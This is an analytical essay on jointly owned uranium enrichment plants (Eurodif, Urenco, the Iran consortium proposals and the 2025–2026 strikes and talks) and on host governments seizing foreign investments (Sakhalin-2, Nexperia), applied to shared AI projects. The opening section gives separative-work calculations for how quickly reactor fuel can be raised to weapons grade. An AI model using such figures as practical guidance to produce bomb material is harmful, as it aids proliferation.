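About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and bomb designers want about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, collect near the wall. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades. An operator who wants bomb material can pass reactor-grade uranium through the same machines again, or rearrange the pipes between them.

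Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. They assign each kilogram of uranium, of which a fraction x is uranium-235, the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

and the work equals the value of the product and the waste minus the value of the feed. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 193 units. Most of that work comes early, as the table shows for a plant whose later stages discard nothing poorer than natural uranium.

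| Level reached | Share of the work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 3.67% | 73% |
| 20% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% |

A plant that fuels one large power reactor does roughly 120,000 units of enrichment work a year. If its host seized it along with a tonne of finished 3.67% fuel, making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, would take about 1,300 more units. The plant could do that in four days, plus the time needed to rearrange the pipes. Starting from natural uranium would take about fifteen days. A shared plant big enough to be commercially useful would therefore be more dangerous in its host's hands than a small national one.

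### Iran's stake in Eurodif

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed Eurodif in 1973 to build an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran, then under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, took over the Swedish 10% share in 1975. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method than centrifuges.

Iran agreed to lend the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment, according to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989). Iran held its Eurodif shares through Sofidif, which was 60% French and 40% Iranian and owned 25% of Eurodif. Iran's indirect stake was therefore 10%, which entitled it to a tenth of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

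Iran could probably not have used its stake in Eurodif to block decisions against French wishes. Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* describes the stake as a blocking minority, but the 25% block belonged to Sofidif, where France had the majority. France also had the plant and the technology, and the operation fell under French courts and French law alone. According to Arms Control Today, an advantage of this arrangement is that partners who only put up money have little chance to divert material or copy the technology. But it also notes that partners who cannot see the technology struggle to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in a newer method.

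The Iranian revolution ended the arrangement in 1979, the year the plant started up. The new government suspended its payments and stopped stating how much enriched uranium it needed. In June it announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would buy no more enrichment. Iran therefore broke the contract before France's commitment to it could be tested.

Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration and had a Paris court freeze about nine billion francs that France owed Iran under the loan. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982 because a foreign state's public money normally has immunity. The Court of Cassation overturned that decision in 1984, and in 1989 it upheld a ruling that kept the freeze in place. Immunity did not apply because Iran had put the loan into a commercial project and the French claims arose from that project. The $1 billion that had bought Iran its place in Eurodif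 had become security for the French companies' claims against Iran.

### Hostages, bombs and the settlement of 1991

Some writers have linked the loan dispute to violence against France in the 1980s, and the link is strongest for hostage-taking. In 1986 pro-Iranian militiamen in Lebanon were holding eight French hostages and listed repayment of the loan among their demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986). Both governments denied any connection. Still, French officials repeatedly said they hoped a settlement would lead Iran to use its influence with the captors (The Christian Science Monitor, *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*). On 29 October France announced a partial agreement with Iran, and within weeks Iran's news agency confirmed that $330 million had arrived (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986). The militiamen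 had other grievances, and France was arming Iraq in its war against Iran, so they might well have taken hostages without the loan dispute.

The evidence is weaker for the Paris bombings of September 1986, which killed 10 people and wounded more than 160. The bombers demanded the release of three prisoners. In *Les attentats de 1986 en France (Partie 2)*, Didier Bigo weighed several theories of Iranian and Hezbollah involvement but questioned explanations that treat such attacks as a government's indirect strategy.

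A third theory, advanced by the writer Dominique Lorentz, links Eurodif to the murder of its former head, Georges Besse. A young couple shot him dead near his Paris home on 17 November 1986, when he was chairman of the carmaker Renault. Police immediately suspected Action Directe, a French far-left group (Los Angeles Times, *Renault Chief Slain in Paris*). Four of its members later received life sentences, two for the murder and two for helping, according to the encyclopedia entry *Georges Besse*. The group's leaflets cited job cuts at Renault, although the defendants denied responsibility at their trial. A history of the group in Books & Ideas (2025) lists Besse among its victims. A French engineering journal, Annales des Mines (2011), complained that the precise causes of the murder were still unclear, but that uncertainty is not evidence of an Iranian motive.

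Repayment continued to follow wider relations between France and Iran. In December 1987, after the two countries had apparently settled a dispute over embassy staff, a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment (MEES, *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan*, 1987). Arbitrators later ruled for each side in related cases. In February 1991 they ordered the French reactor builder Framatome to pay Iran 550 million francs, or $110 million (MEES, *Arbitrators Order Framatome to Pay Iran FF550mn*, 1991). In October they ordered Iran to pay three French companies $716 million for a cancelled power station (MEES, *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute*, 1991).

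The two governments reached a final settlement at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French companies received compensation, partly through an export insurer. American consumer prices had risen to about two and a half times their 1975 level, so the money Iran got back was worth roughly two-thirds of the original loan after inflation.

Iran remained an indirect shareholder and had changed its mind about nuclear power, so it asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Western countries had by then imposed sanctions on Iran, and Iran never received the fuel.

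According to Arms Control Today, Iran treats this refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and as a reason to produce all its own fuel. This account is one-sided, because Iran had cancelled its orders in 1979 and the French companies had a real claim. But the episode supports a narrower complaint. France honoured Iran's financial claim after twelve years of litigation and bargaining, and Iran kept its shares, but neither the settlement nor the shares got it any uranium. Foreign funds were in a similar position in June 2026, when they kept their shares in Anthropic while their countries lost access to its best models.

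### Urenco and the Khan leak

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany chose a more equal arrangement. Under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, they developed centrifuges together, and their joint company, Urenco, came to run a plant in each country. A treaty governs the company, so no single host can change the rules by changing its own law. If one government seized its local plant, the other two would still have working plants and the same technology.

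No government broke the Urenco agreement, but one badly supervised employee still spread the technology from the three allies that shared it to states none of them would have chosen. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the project from 1972 to 1975. He saw secret designs, translated some of them, and took what he had learned home to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, descends from one of the European designs Khan took.

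Urenco later built a plant in the United States on different terms, which the Washington Institute describes as a "black box" model. The host country has the plant on its soil but takes no part in the technology, and Americans have no access to the workings of the centrifuges. France accepted similar terms when it replaced the Eurodif plant with a centrifuge plant. The French state company Areva bought half of Urenco's centrifuge-making business, but the machines still arrive sealed.

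The host can still use the centrifuges it has, even though sealing stops it from copying them. If the United States expelled Urenco's staff, it could try to keep the plant running, although it would have trouble repairing the centrifuges and could not easily build more. Urenco's owners can tolerate this risk because the United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945. If the host had none, the main danger would be four days' use of the plant, and the sealed machines might well keep working that long.

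### Proposals for a plant in Iran

In February 2005 an expert group appointed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and led by its former safeguards chief, Bruno Pellaud, published *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The options included guaranteeing fuel supplies, converting national plants to joint ownership, and building new jointly owned plants. The group thought that staff from several countries would watch one another and make it harder for the host to turn a plant to military use. It also recognised that joint operation could spread knowledge of the technology. It did not choose a site or set of owners.

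That September, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the UN General Assembly that Iran would let public and private foreign companies become partners in its enrichment programme. The plant would be in Iran, but he did not say who would run it or how much of the technology the partners would see.

Russia proposed instead that Iran keep some earlier stages of fuel production at home, give up enrichment and join a venture to enrich uranium on Russian soil. The plan was close to Eurodif, with Russia in place of France. Iran gave mixed signals about it.

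An article in The Forward described a more detailed design, in which Iran, Britain, France and Germany would sign a treaty and become shareholders in a commercial partnership. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich anywhere else. The partnership's board would set policy, control the budget and appoint an international company to run the plant, where Western scientists and engineers would be present day and night.

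The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel has argued for putting every enrichment plant in the world under multinational control, with Urenco as the model. *Rethinking Multinational Consortia* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) summarises his case that this would make diversion harder and make it harder for countries such as Iran to justify a national plant. According to Global Village Space, he and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, proposed a regional version in October 2023. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would fund the consortium and own shares in it, and their engineers would have access to Iranian facilities.

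Urenco's American plant uses sealed machines to keep the technology from the host. In this Gulf design, Iran is the host and already has the technology, and its partners would gain access to it. That might reassure them about what Iran was doing. But even if the consortium lowered the risk from Iran, it could add to the risk from its neighbours by giving two more countries some of the knowledge needed to enrich uranium.

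### The Gulf consortium of 2025

The United States and Iran began new nuclear talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator. In May, Iranian media promoted a plan like the one from 2023. Iran would enrich uranium only to low levels and supply fuel to its Arab partners, and representatives of those partners, possibly joined by Americans, would stay at the site permanently (RFE/RL, *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*). The origin of the idea is disputed. A spokesman for Steve Witkoff, the American envoy, denied that Iran had proposed it (The Week, *Iran proposes regional nuclear consortium with Saudi Arabia, UAE*, 2025). Iran later said it had only responded positively to someone else's suggestion and would not give up enrichment at home (Ynetnews, *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment*).

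On 31 May, Witkoff sent Iran a written offer that included a regional consortium, an idea Oman had raised, under IAEA and American monitoring (Axios, *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*, 2025). Arab states would operate the new plants. Iran could keep enriching to low levels at home for several years until the plants opened, but would then have to stop completely (Ynetnews, *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran*).

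Omani and Saudi officials had discussed building the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf. American negotiators could then say that Iran had stopped enriching on its own soil, while Iranian leaders could say that it was still enriching. Two Iranian officials were open to this but wanted to bargain for an Iranian island, perhaps Kish or Qeshm, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*. That would have kept enrichment on Iranian soil, as in Iran's own offer.

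| Arrangement | Location | Owners | Operator | Who holds the technology | If the host expels its partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurodif | France | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium, Iran | French company | France | France keeps the plant, and partners lose their fuel |
| Urenco's American plant | United States | Urenco | Urenco | Urenco's European partners | The host has machines that it cannot copy |
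| Russian offer, 2005 | Russia | Russia and Iran | Russia | Russia | Iran loses its fuel |
| Iranian offer, 2005 | Iran | Iran and foreign companies | Not settled | Iran | Iran keeps a working plant |
| Partnership with three European states | Iran | Four governments | International company | Iran | Iran keeps a working plant |
| Gulf partnership, 2023 and May 2025 | Iran | Iran, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates | Iran, with partners on site | Iran, with some access for partners | Iran keeps the plant, and partners keep what they learned |
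| American offer, May 2025 | Outside Iran, perhaps on an island | Regional states | Arab states | Not settled | Iran loses its fuel but still knows how to enrich |

Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American offer on 4 June and called an end to enrichment inside Iran "out of the question" (Sinaiee 2025, *Island vibes?*). He argued that power stations would be useless to a country that had to ask the United States for fuel. The Eurodif experience gave that argument some force. The Iranian daily Farhikhtegan had also raised questions about moving enriched material to a Gulf state (Iran International).

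If the plant were in Iran, its partners would have to rely on Iran's promise not to expel them, and if it were elsewhere, Iran would have to rely on a foreign host to keep sending fuel. Splitting the plant between two countries, as Urenco does, would have shared the risk more evenly, but the half in Iran would still have been large enough to make bomb material.

### The strikes of June 2025

Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium grew quickly while negotiators discussed island sites for a shared enrichment plant. IAEA reports put the stock at about 275 kilograms in February 2025 and 409 in May. The increase alone was enough for about three bombs if enriched further. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building a bomb.

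Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks. It bombed nuclear sites and air defences and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June with strikes on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and on the nuclear complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later. Israel's attack was preventive in the terms used here, because Israel expected Iran to become harder to stop. Israel called it pre-emptive, but Iran had no nuclear weapon to use.

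The strikes damaged much of the programme, but Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, probably most of it underground at Isfahan. That would be enough for up to 11 bombs if Iran enriched it further. Each bomb would need only about 100 more units of separative work, less than a day's output from a plant that fuels one reactor. Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so other governments knew less about the remaining material than before.

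### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has suggested that Iran had offered before the attack to dilute its highly enriched uranium (Arms Control Today, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and American bases in the region, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz. The fighting stopped on 8 April (Xinhua, *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks*, 2026).

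The negotiations that followed focused on Iran's existing uranium. In May Iran offered to send some of it abroad but refused to dismantle its facilities (Bloomberg, *Iran Makes New Offer on Uranium in Response to US, WSJ Says*, 2026). President Trump suggested that Iran might suspend enrichment for 20 years instead of ending it permanently. On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and sanctions.

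Under the leaked text, Iran would keep its enriched uranium in the country and dilute it under IAEA supervision. Iran would also get access to frozen funds, waivers for oil exports and a $300 billion reconstruction plan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Regime's uranium to be diluted in Iran, with IAEA supervision, MoU establishes*. American officials described dilution as the minimum and said the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently (Associated Press, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). Later talks were to settle how the uranium would be handled (AFP, *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*, 2026).

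Those terms amounted to benefit sharing, and both sides could take back much of what they had promised. Washington could cancel its waivers, and Iran could keep its undiluted uranium and use it later, so each government had a reason to wait for the other to take the first irreversible step.

### After the sixty days

The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. Al-Monitor reported that the memorandum had collapsed soon after it was signed, and by November the Trump administration wanted nuclear concessions from Iran at the start, while Iran wanted Washington to meet seven demands first. On 5 November an Iranian official said that Tehran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after Washington met those demands (Reuters, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026).

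Mediators tried to break the deadlock with small exchanges. Under a Qatari plan, the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports and release some frozen money on the first day, and Iran would let IAEA inspectors into the bombed sites. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz on the second day, and detailed nuclear talks would follow, according to *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran's nuclear program, officials say* (Associated Press, 2026). An earlier draft would have sent the highly enriched uranium to a third country or reduced it (ANI, 2026). China and Russia would have guaranteed a deal, according to *Draft US-Iran framework outlines possible transfer of enriched uranium to 3rd country* (i24NEWS, 2026).

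Reports in November conflicted. On 10 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik cited Al Arabiya's account of a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap enrichment inside Iran at 3.67% (Sputnik, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026). Five days later, Iran's foreign ministry denied that it had held nuclear talks or planned to reduce enrichment (Sputnik, *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately*, 2026). By 21 November, the negotiations had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's security chief also ruled out sending the uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). In early December, Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States but was still willing to talk.

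None of these reported terms included a regional consortium, so it was probably no longer on offer in practice, although neither government is known to have ruled it out. It would also have been less useful by then, because a joint plant can control future enrichment but does nothing about 440 kilograms of uranium already close to weapons grade. Many of the American bases that Iran had attacked were in the Gulf states that would have been its partners. Saudi Arabia may also need a shared plant less. In July, Iranian state media cited a report that Trump had approved a nuclear agreement under which the Saudis might enrich uranium themselves (Press TV, *Trump approves nuclear deal allowing Saudi uranium enrichment despite proliferation concerns*, 2026).

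### Would foreign partners have prevented the strikes?

Owning a stake in a plant gives a state a reason not to attack it, but in most versions of the consortium the states that bombed Iran would not have owned shares. Partners such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, which were not preparing to attack Natanz, could have protected the plant only indirectly, by making Israel and the United States less willing to harm it or less afraid of it. Responsible Statecraft argues along these lines that a consortium would turn the Gulf states from bystanders at risk in a conflict into guarantors of a deal.

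Past attacks suggest that foreign staff offer limited protection. When Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in 1981, its government said it had chosen a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be away. The raid still killed a French technician. IAEA inspectors were in Iran when Israel attacked in June 2025, though not at the sites Israel hit. That September, Israel struck Hamas leaders in Qatar, a close American partner, and killed a Qatari security officer. Netanyahu later apologised to Qatar under American pressure, but the prospect of diplomatic consequences had not prevented the strike.

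The Bushehr power station is the best example of a site where foreign staff may have deterred an attack. More than 200 Russians were working there in June 2025, and President Putin said that Israel had agreed to ensure their safety. Israel did not bomb the reactor, but it had other reasons not to. A strike could have spread radiation around the Gulf, and the reactor was not central to any weapons programme. Israel most wanted to destroy Fordow and Natanz, so having Russian or Saudi engineers there might have been less of a deterrent.

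Patell and Guest's model separates the two kinds of protection. In the earlier example, a state would tolerate a 20% risk of domination before attacking. If foreign deaths and angry partners made attacking 50% worse for the state, it would tolerate 30%. A state that put the risk at 40% would still attack. If partners at the plant convinced it that the risk was only 15%, it would hold back even without those added consequences. Foreign staff would probably have protected the plant more by reporting what they saw there than by being at risk of dying in an attack.

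Staff from partner countries working at one plant could not have ruled out a secret plant elsewhere. Iran had begun building both Natanz and Fordow in secret, and Israel would have worried about a third site whatever the partners reported. Washington would have found American staff more persuasive than Gulf staff, and Israel would have found it harder to bomb a site where Americans worked. Iran's version of the plan allowed for American staff, so it was the version most likely to have prevented a strike.

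Even that protection would have lasted only while Iran let the foreigners stay. Expelling them would have alarmed other governments, but a plant large enough to fuel a reactor could have produced bomb material within days, perhaps too little time to verify the threat, consult allies and act. Israel might therefore have preferred to attack while the foreigners were still there. Israel would have had much less reason to strike a plant in Oman or Saudi Arabia, but under the American offer Iran would have kept enriching at home for years while its neighbours built it.

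## Foreign investors and host governments: the obsolescing bargain

Iran's partners in a shared enrichment plant would have had to trust Iran not to expel them once the plant was running. Companies that build mines, oil fields and factories abroad have long run the same risk. In his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, the economist Raymond Vernon argued that bargaining power passes from the investor to the host state once the investor has built something it cannot move. Later writers call this theory the obsolescing bargain.

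### How the bargain shifts

A mining company can usually choose among several countries that want its money and skills, and nobody knows yet whether the mine will be profitable, so the host offers low taxes and a large share of the profits. Once the company has built the mine, it can no longer credibly threaten to leave, because its shafts and smelters are worth little anywhere else. If the mine succeeds, the risk that justified the generous terms is gone, and the profits look excessive to ministers who did not sign the contract. By then, local engineers have also learned to run the mine. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the first deal favours the company, but its assets then become hostages and the host gains the upper hand.

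Suppose a mine costs the company 100 to build and then earns 200 over its life, after running costs. The contract gives the company 60% of the 200.

| Company's share | Company receives | Overall result | Would it build on these terms? | Once the mine exists, would it stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | Gains 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 45% | 90 | Loses 10 | No | Yes |
| 20% | 40 | Loses 60 | No | Yes |

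After construction, the company cannot recover the 100 it spent. If the government then cuts the company's share from 60% to 20%, the government's take doubles from 80 to 160 and the company's falls from 120 to 40. Compared with never having invested, the company loses 60 if it stays and 100 if it leaves.

The company's expertise only partly protects it. If the government could earn just 100 from the mine by itself, keeping the company would add another 100. An even split of that gain would give the company 50, half of what it spent on construction. Even if the government could earn nothing alone, an even split would give the company 100, only enough to recover that spending.

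The obsolescing bargain is Fearon's commitment problem, but a company that expects the host government to break its promise does not invest, whereas the declining state in Fearon's model attacks. A government invited to join a rival's AI project could respond in either way, by keeping its money and researchers in its own project or by sabotaging the rival's.

### From seizure to quieter methods

Stephen Kobrin, who studied multinational companies, counted how often developing countries forced foreign owners out. He treated all the takings in one industry, country and year as a single act, so an act could involve one firm or dozens. His database records 598 acts in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985. The 1970s had roughly three times as many as the 1960s, with a peak of 83 in 1975.

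A minority of governments carried out most of the expropriations. The 79 countries had more than 300 regimes over the period, and 28 of them carried out 374 of the 598 acts. Most governments could therefore have seized foreign mines and factories but rarely or never did, which suggests that the obsolescing bargain describes a temptation governments face more than what they usually do. Oil companies were especially exposed. Of the oil subsidiaries that governments took, 94% were more than 85% foreign-owned, compared with 60% for all industries. Local partners may have offered some protection, or oil companies may have had few of them.

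Open seizures had fallen to fewer than 20 a year by the late 1970s. Kobrin expected the decline to last, because governments had already taken many of the assets they cared about most and had learned to get what they wanted through taxes and regulation. Minor (1994) extended the count to 1992 and found that it had lasted. By then many developing countries protected foreign investors and were selling state companies, so they had little interest in acquiring more. But the decline was not permanent. Decker and Bucheli identify three waves of takeovers since 1900, and in the 2000s Venezuela and Bolivia again took control of foreign oil and gas projects.

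"Creeping" expropriation is harder to count than outright seizure because each step can pass for ordinary regulation. A government raises taxes, tightens labour rules or withholds permits until the owner has little left. Foreign manufacturers in India lost bargaining power gradually over the fifteen years after the country passed restrictive legislation.

The mix of investors' nationalities also affects how safely a government can break a contract. More than 130 interviews with foreign investors in Ukraine, Moldova and Romania indicated that companies from the same country protest more effectively when the host has few investors of other nationalities to turn to. A host with investors from many countries can mistreat one group and still attract money from the rest. This is a problem for proposals to spread AI shares around the world, because if Washington cut off only China, the other owners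 would keep their returns and might well stay quiet.

### Sakhalin-2

Sakhalin-2 produces oil and gas off a Russian island just north of Japan. Russia signed the contract in 1994, when it was short of money and oil cost about $16 a barrel. No Russian company had built a plant to make liquefied natural gas (LNG), which tankers can carry overseas.

The contract was a production-sharing agreement, under which investors pay for development and recover their costs from the output before dividing the rest with the state. Russia received a 6% royalty from the start, but it would receive most of its share of the profits only after the companies had recovered their costs and earned a real return of 17.5%. Every cost overrun therefore delayed that share. By the mid-2000s no Russian company held a stake in the project. Shell owned 55%, and the Japanese companies Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned 25% and 20%.

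In July 2005 Shell announced that the second phase would cost about $20 billion, twice the earlier estimate. Oil was approaching $65 a barrel, and Russia needed foreign capital less than before. In September 2006 its natural resources ministry withdrew the environmental approval for the second phase, which was about 80% complete. The complaint had some basis, because the pipelines had damaged salmon rivers. That December the three companies agreed to sell half the project plus one share to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, for $7.45 billion, which halved each foreign stake. Officials were much less concerned about the environmental complaint after the ownership changed.

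Gazprom paid for control, which distinguishes the sale from many of the seizures Kobrin studied. If the companies had spent 80% of $20 billion, half of their spending was roughly $8 billion. Gazprom therefore paid about what half the construction had cost, and little for the risks the other companies had taken. The companies sold even though their contract provided for international arbitration.

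Russia honoured the smaller stakes for the next fifteen years, while Gazprom used Shell's experience with LNG and sold gas to Japanese buyers. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Shell said it would leave. On 30 June President Putin ordered the project transferred from its Bermuda-registered operating company to a new Russian one. Foreign shareholders had a month to apply for equivalent shares in the new company. Registration in Bermuda did not protect them, because the wells, pipelines and LNG plant were all in Russia.

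Shell did not apply, and Gazprom eventually took over its stake. Mitsui and Mitsubishi applied and were accepted. In June 2026 Gazprom controlled about 77.5% of the project, Mitsui 12.5% and Mitsubishi 10%, according to ДВ-РОСС's *Япония и США согласовывают продление допуска на импорт СПГ с «Сахалина-2»* (2026). Japan intends to keep the two Japanese companies' shares. Sakhalin-2 supplied 8.6% of Japan's LNG imports in 2025, on a route that avoids the Strait of Hormuz, according to Герцен's *Япония сохранит доли в нефтегазовых проектах "Сахалин-1" и "Сахалин-2" ради энергобезопасности* (2026).

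Russia held all of Sakhalin-2's physical assets and could revoke the foreign stakes by decree. It let the Japanese investors keep theirs even though Japan had joined the sanctions against it, most likely because it wanted to keep selling the gas. Shipping the project's crude oil to Japan now requires an American sanctions licence as well as Moscow's consent. Washington extended that licence to 18 December 2026, according to Тюлюбаева's *США вновь дали отсрочку для "Сахалина-2" ради японского рынка*.

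Neither Japan nor the Netherlands, where Shell was then based, was considering an attack on Russia. The case is therefore evidence about whether a host government honours a foreign stake, but not about whether such a stake deters an attack.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019. The Dutch government feared that the technology would leave the country, whereas Russia in 2006 had wanted a larger share of the profits.

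On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law, to gain the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. No minister had invoked the act since 1952. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, of improperly transferring assets, money and technology abroad. A week later, an Amsterdam court granted a petition from Nexperia itself, suspending Zhang and putting all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The government said it had played no part in those measures.

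American pressure also mattered. Wingtech was already on a list of companies that needed a licence to receive American technology. At the end of September 2025, Washington extended the restriction to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. Orrick's *China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) describes a Dutch record of a conversation in June 2025, in which American officials indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption. The Dutch may have had good reasons of their own to distrust him, but the sequence shows how a stronger state can put pressure on a host that has no quarrel with an investor. A neutral country such as Singapore, which the MAGIC proposal suggests as a possible site, could face similar demands from Washington or Beijing.

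China could retaliate because neither country held the whole business. Nexperia made its wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. About 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, that cut the wafers and packaged and tested the chips. On 4 October China banned the export of certain components from Nexperia's Chinese operations, as Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) confirmed. European carmakers soon worried about running out of chips.

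The Dutch government gave way to the pressure. On 1 November the United States and China announced that exports would resume, and Washington then suspended its ownership rule for a year. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. But the court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not get its company back. A partner that the host is afraid to offend may be able to get one decision reversed without recovering its stake.

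Since then the company has in effect split in two. European staff cannot use the Chinese plants, which get no wafers from Europe. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). These losses were nearly three times its operating income before one-off items. Wingtech's net loss widened from 2.8 billion to 8.7 billion yuan.

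By late 2026 each side was using its own courts. Wingtech sued in Guangdong province for 8 billion yuan, about $1.18 billion, and demanded that the Dutch measures end or that Nexperia hand over its shares for nothing. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reported that on 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw its two main demands and stop obstructing Nexperia, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China.

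The officials appointed by the Dutch court may now look for new investors. Wingtech says they proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese companies while outsiders take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or divide the company, and say Wingtech has already separated the Chinese part. The split Wingtech describes would largely match what each side already physically controls.

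### What would protect a partner in an AI project

Investors rely on four main protections:

- the host still needs their technology, supplies or customers
- they invest in stages
- a treaty lets them take the host to arbitration
- they bring in partners whom the host fears to offend

Japanese investors probably kept their shares in Sakhalin-2 because Gazprom could not easily send that gas to customers elsewhere. A joint AI project might need its foreign partner for less time. Once both partners have paid for a training run, neither can recover the money, just as with a mine, but the result is easier to take. The host can copy the weights without moving a machine or interrupting the work. It could even use its copy in secret while the partner kept paying, which no government could do with a gas field. The finished model might also do the work of the partner's researchers. Foreign oil companies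 lost their advantage over years as local engineers gained experience, whereas an AI project could reproduce its partner's expertise in the model it was set up to build.

When a company invests in stages, a host government that seizes the project early loses its share of the later stages. Suppose the company plans to build a mine in five stages, each costing 20 and earning 40, of which the host receives 16 and the company 24. If the host seizes the mine after the first stage, it gains the company's 24 but loses 64, its share of the four stages that the company will no longer build. After the second stage, its gain and loss are both 48. After the third, it gains 72 and loses only 32, so it seizes the mine. A company that foresees this will stop at two stages. But if the host expects no third stage, it loses nothing by seizing the mine after the second, so the company will not build the second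 stage either. By the same reasoning, it will not build the first.

Stages work better when neither side knows which is the last, as in Stafford and Trager's pact. Even then, a breakthrough might be worth so much that losing all the partner's later payments would not matter.

*Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* makes a strong case that investment treaties now protect companies that refuse to renegotiate. Nexperia is a good test, because the Dutch treaty with China lets investors demand arbitration and contains no exception for national security. In January 2026 Wingtech sought up to $8 billion, according to The Standard's *Wingtech seeks 8 billion yuan damages in new suit against Nexperia* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, a legal analysis of the government's order, considers an expropriation claim doubtful because the minister had not yet blocked any particular decision.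 A claim of unfair treatment looks more plausible, but Wingtech might have to show blatant disregard for the law.

Even a clear win in arbitration would bring only money, probably years later, which could compensate a company but not restore a state's military position. The Dutch treaty requires a six-month cooling-off period before arbitration can begin. At the illustrative 3 percentage points a month used earlier, that wait alone would cut a state's chance of victory by 18 points. The United States and China negotiated over an investment treaty for years without concluding one.

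Influential partners have a mixed record of protecting foreign investments. Japanese shareholders did not prevent the sale of Sakhalin-2 in 2006, and China got the Dutch order suspended but did not recover Nexperia for Wingtech. Bostrom hopes that fear of provoking such partners would make a host keep its pledges to AI shareholders. For example, China could threaten to withhold minerals or components from the United States, which would be a serious threat while American factories needed them. Such threats would be weaker if the project made the host much stronger, which is when the partner would most need them to work.

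### The case for constant renewal

The best objection to this pessimism is that an AI project is never finished in the way a mine is. Chips fail and are replaced by better ones, models go out of date, and data centres need constant power. If each new generation of chips and models requires new contributions from the partner, the partner regains some of the bargaining power it had before construction.

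A foreign partner's leverage depends on what each side supplies. The host usually generates its own electricity, which leaves the partner little leverage there, but supplying chips could give it a great deal. The United States can restrict China's access to the most advanced chips, so it would keep some leverage over a joint project in China. China would have much less over a joint project in the United States, although it could withhold materials that chipmakers and power companies need.

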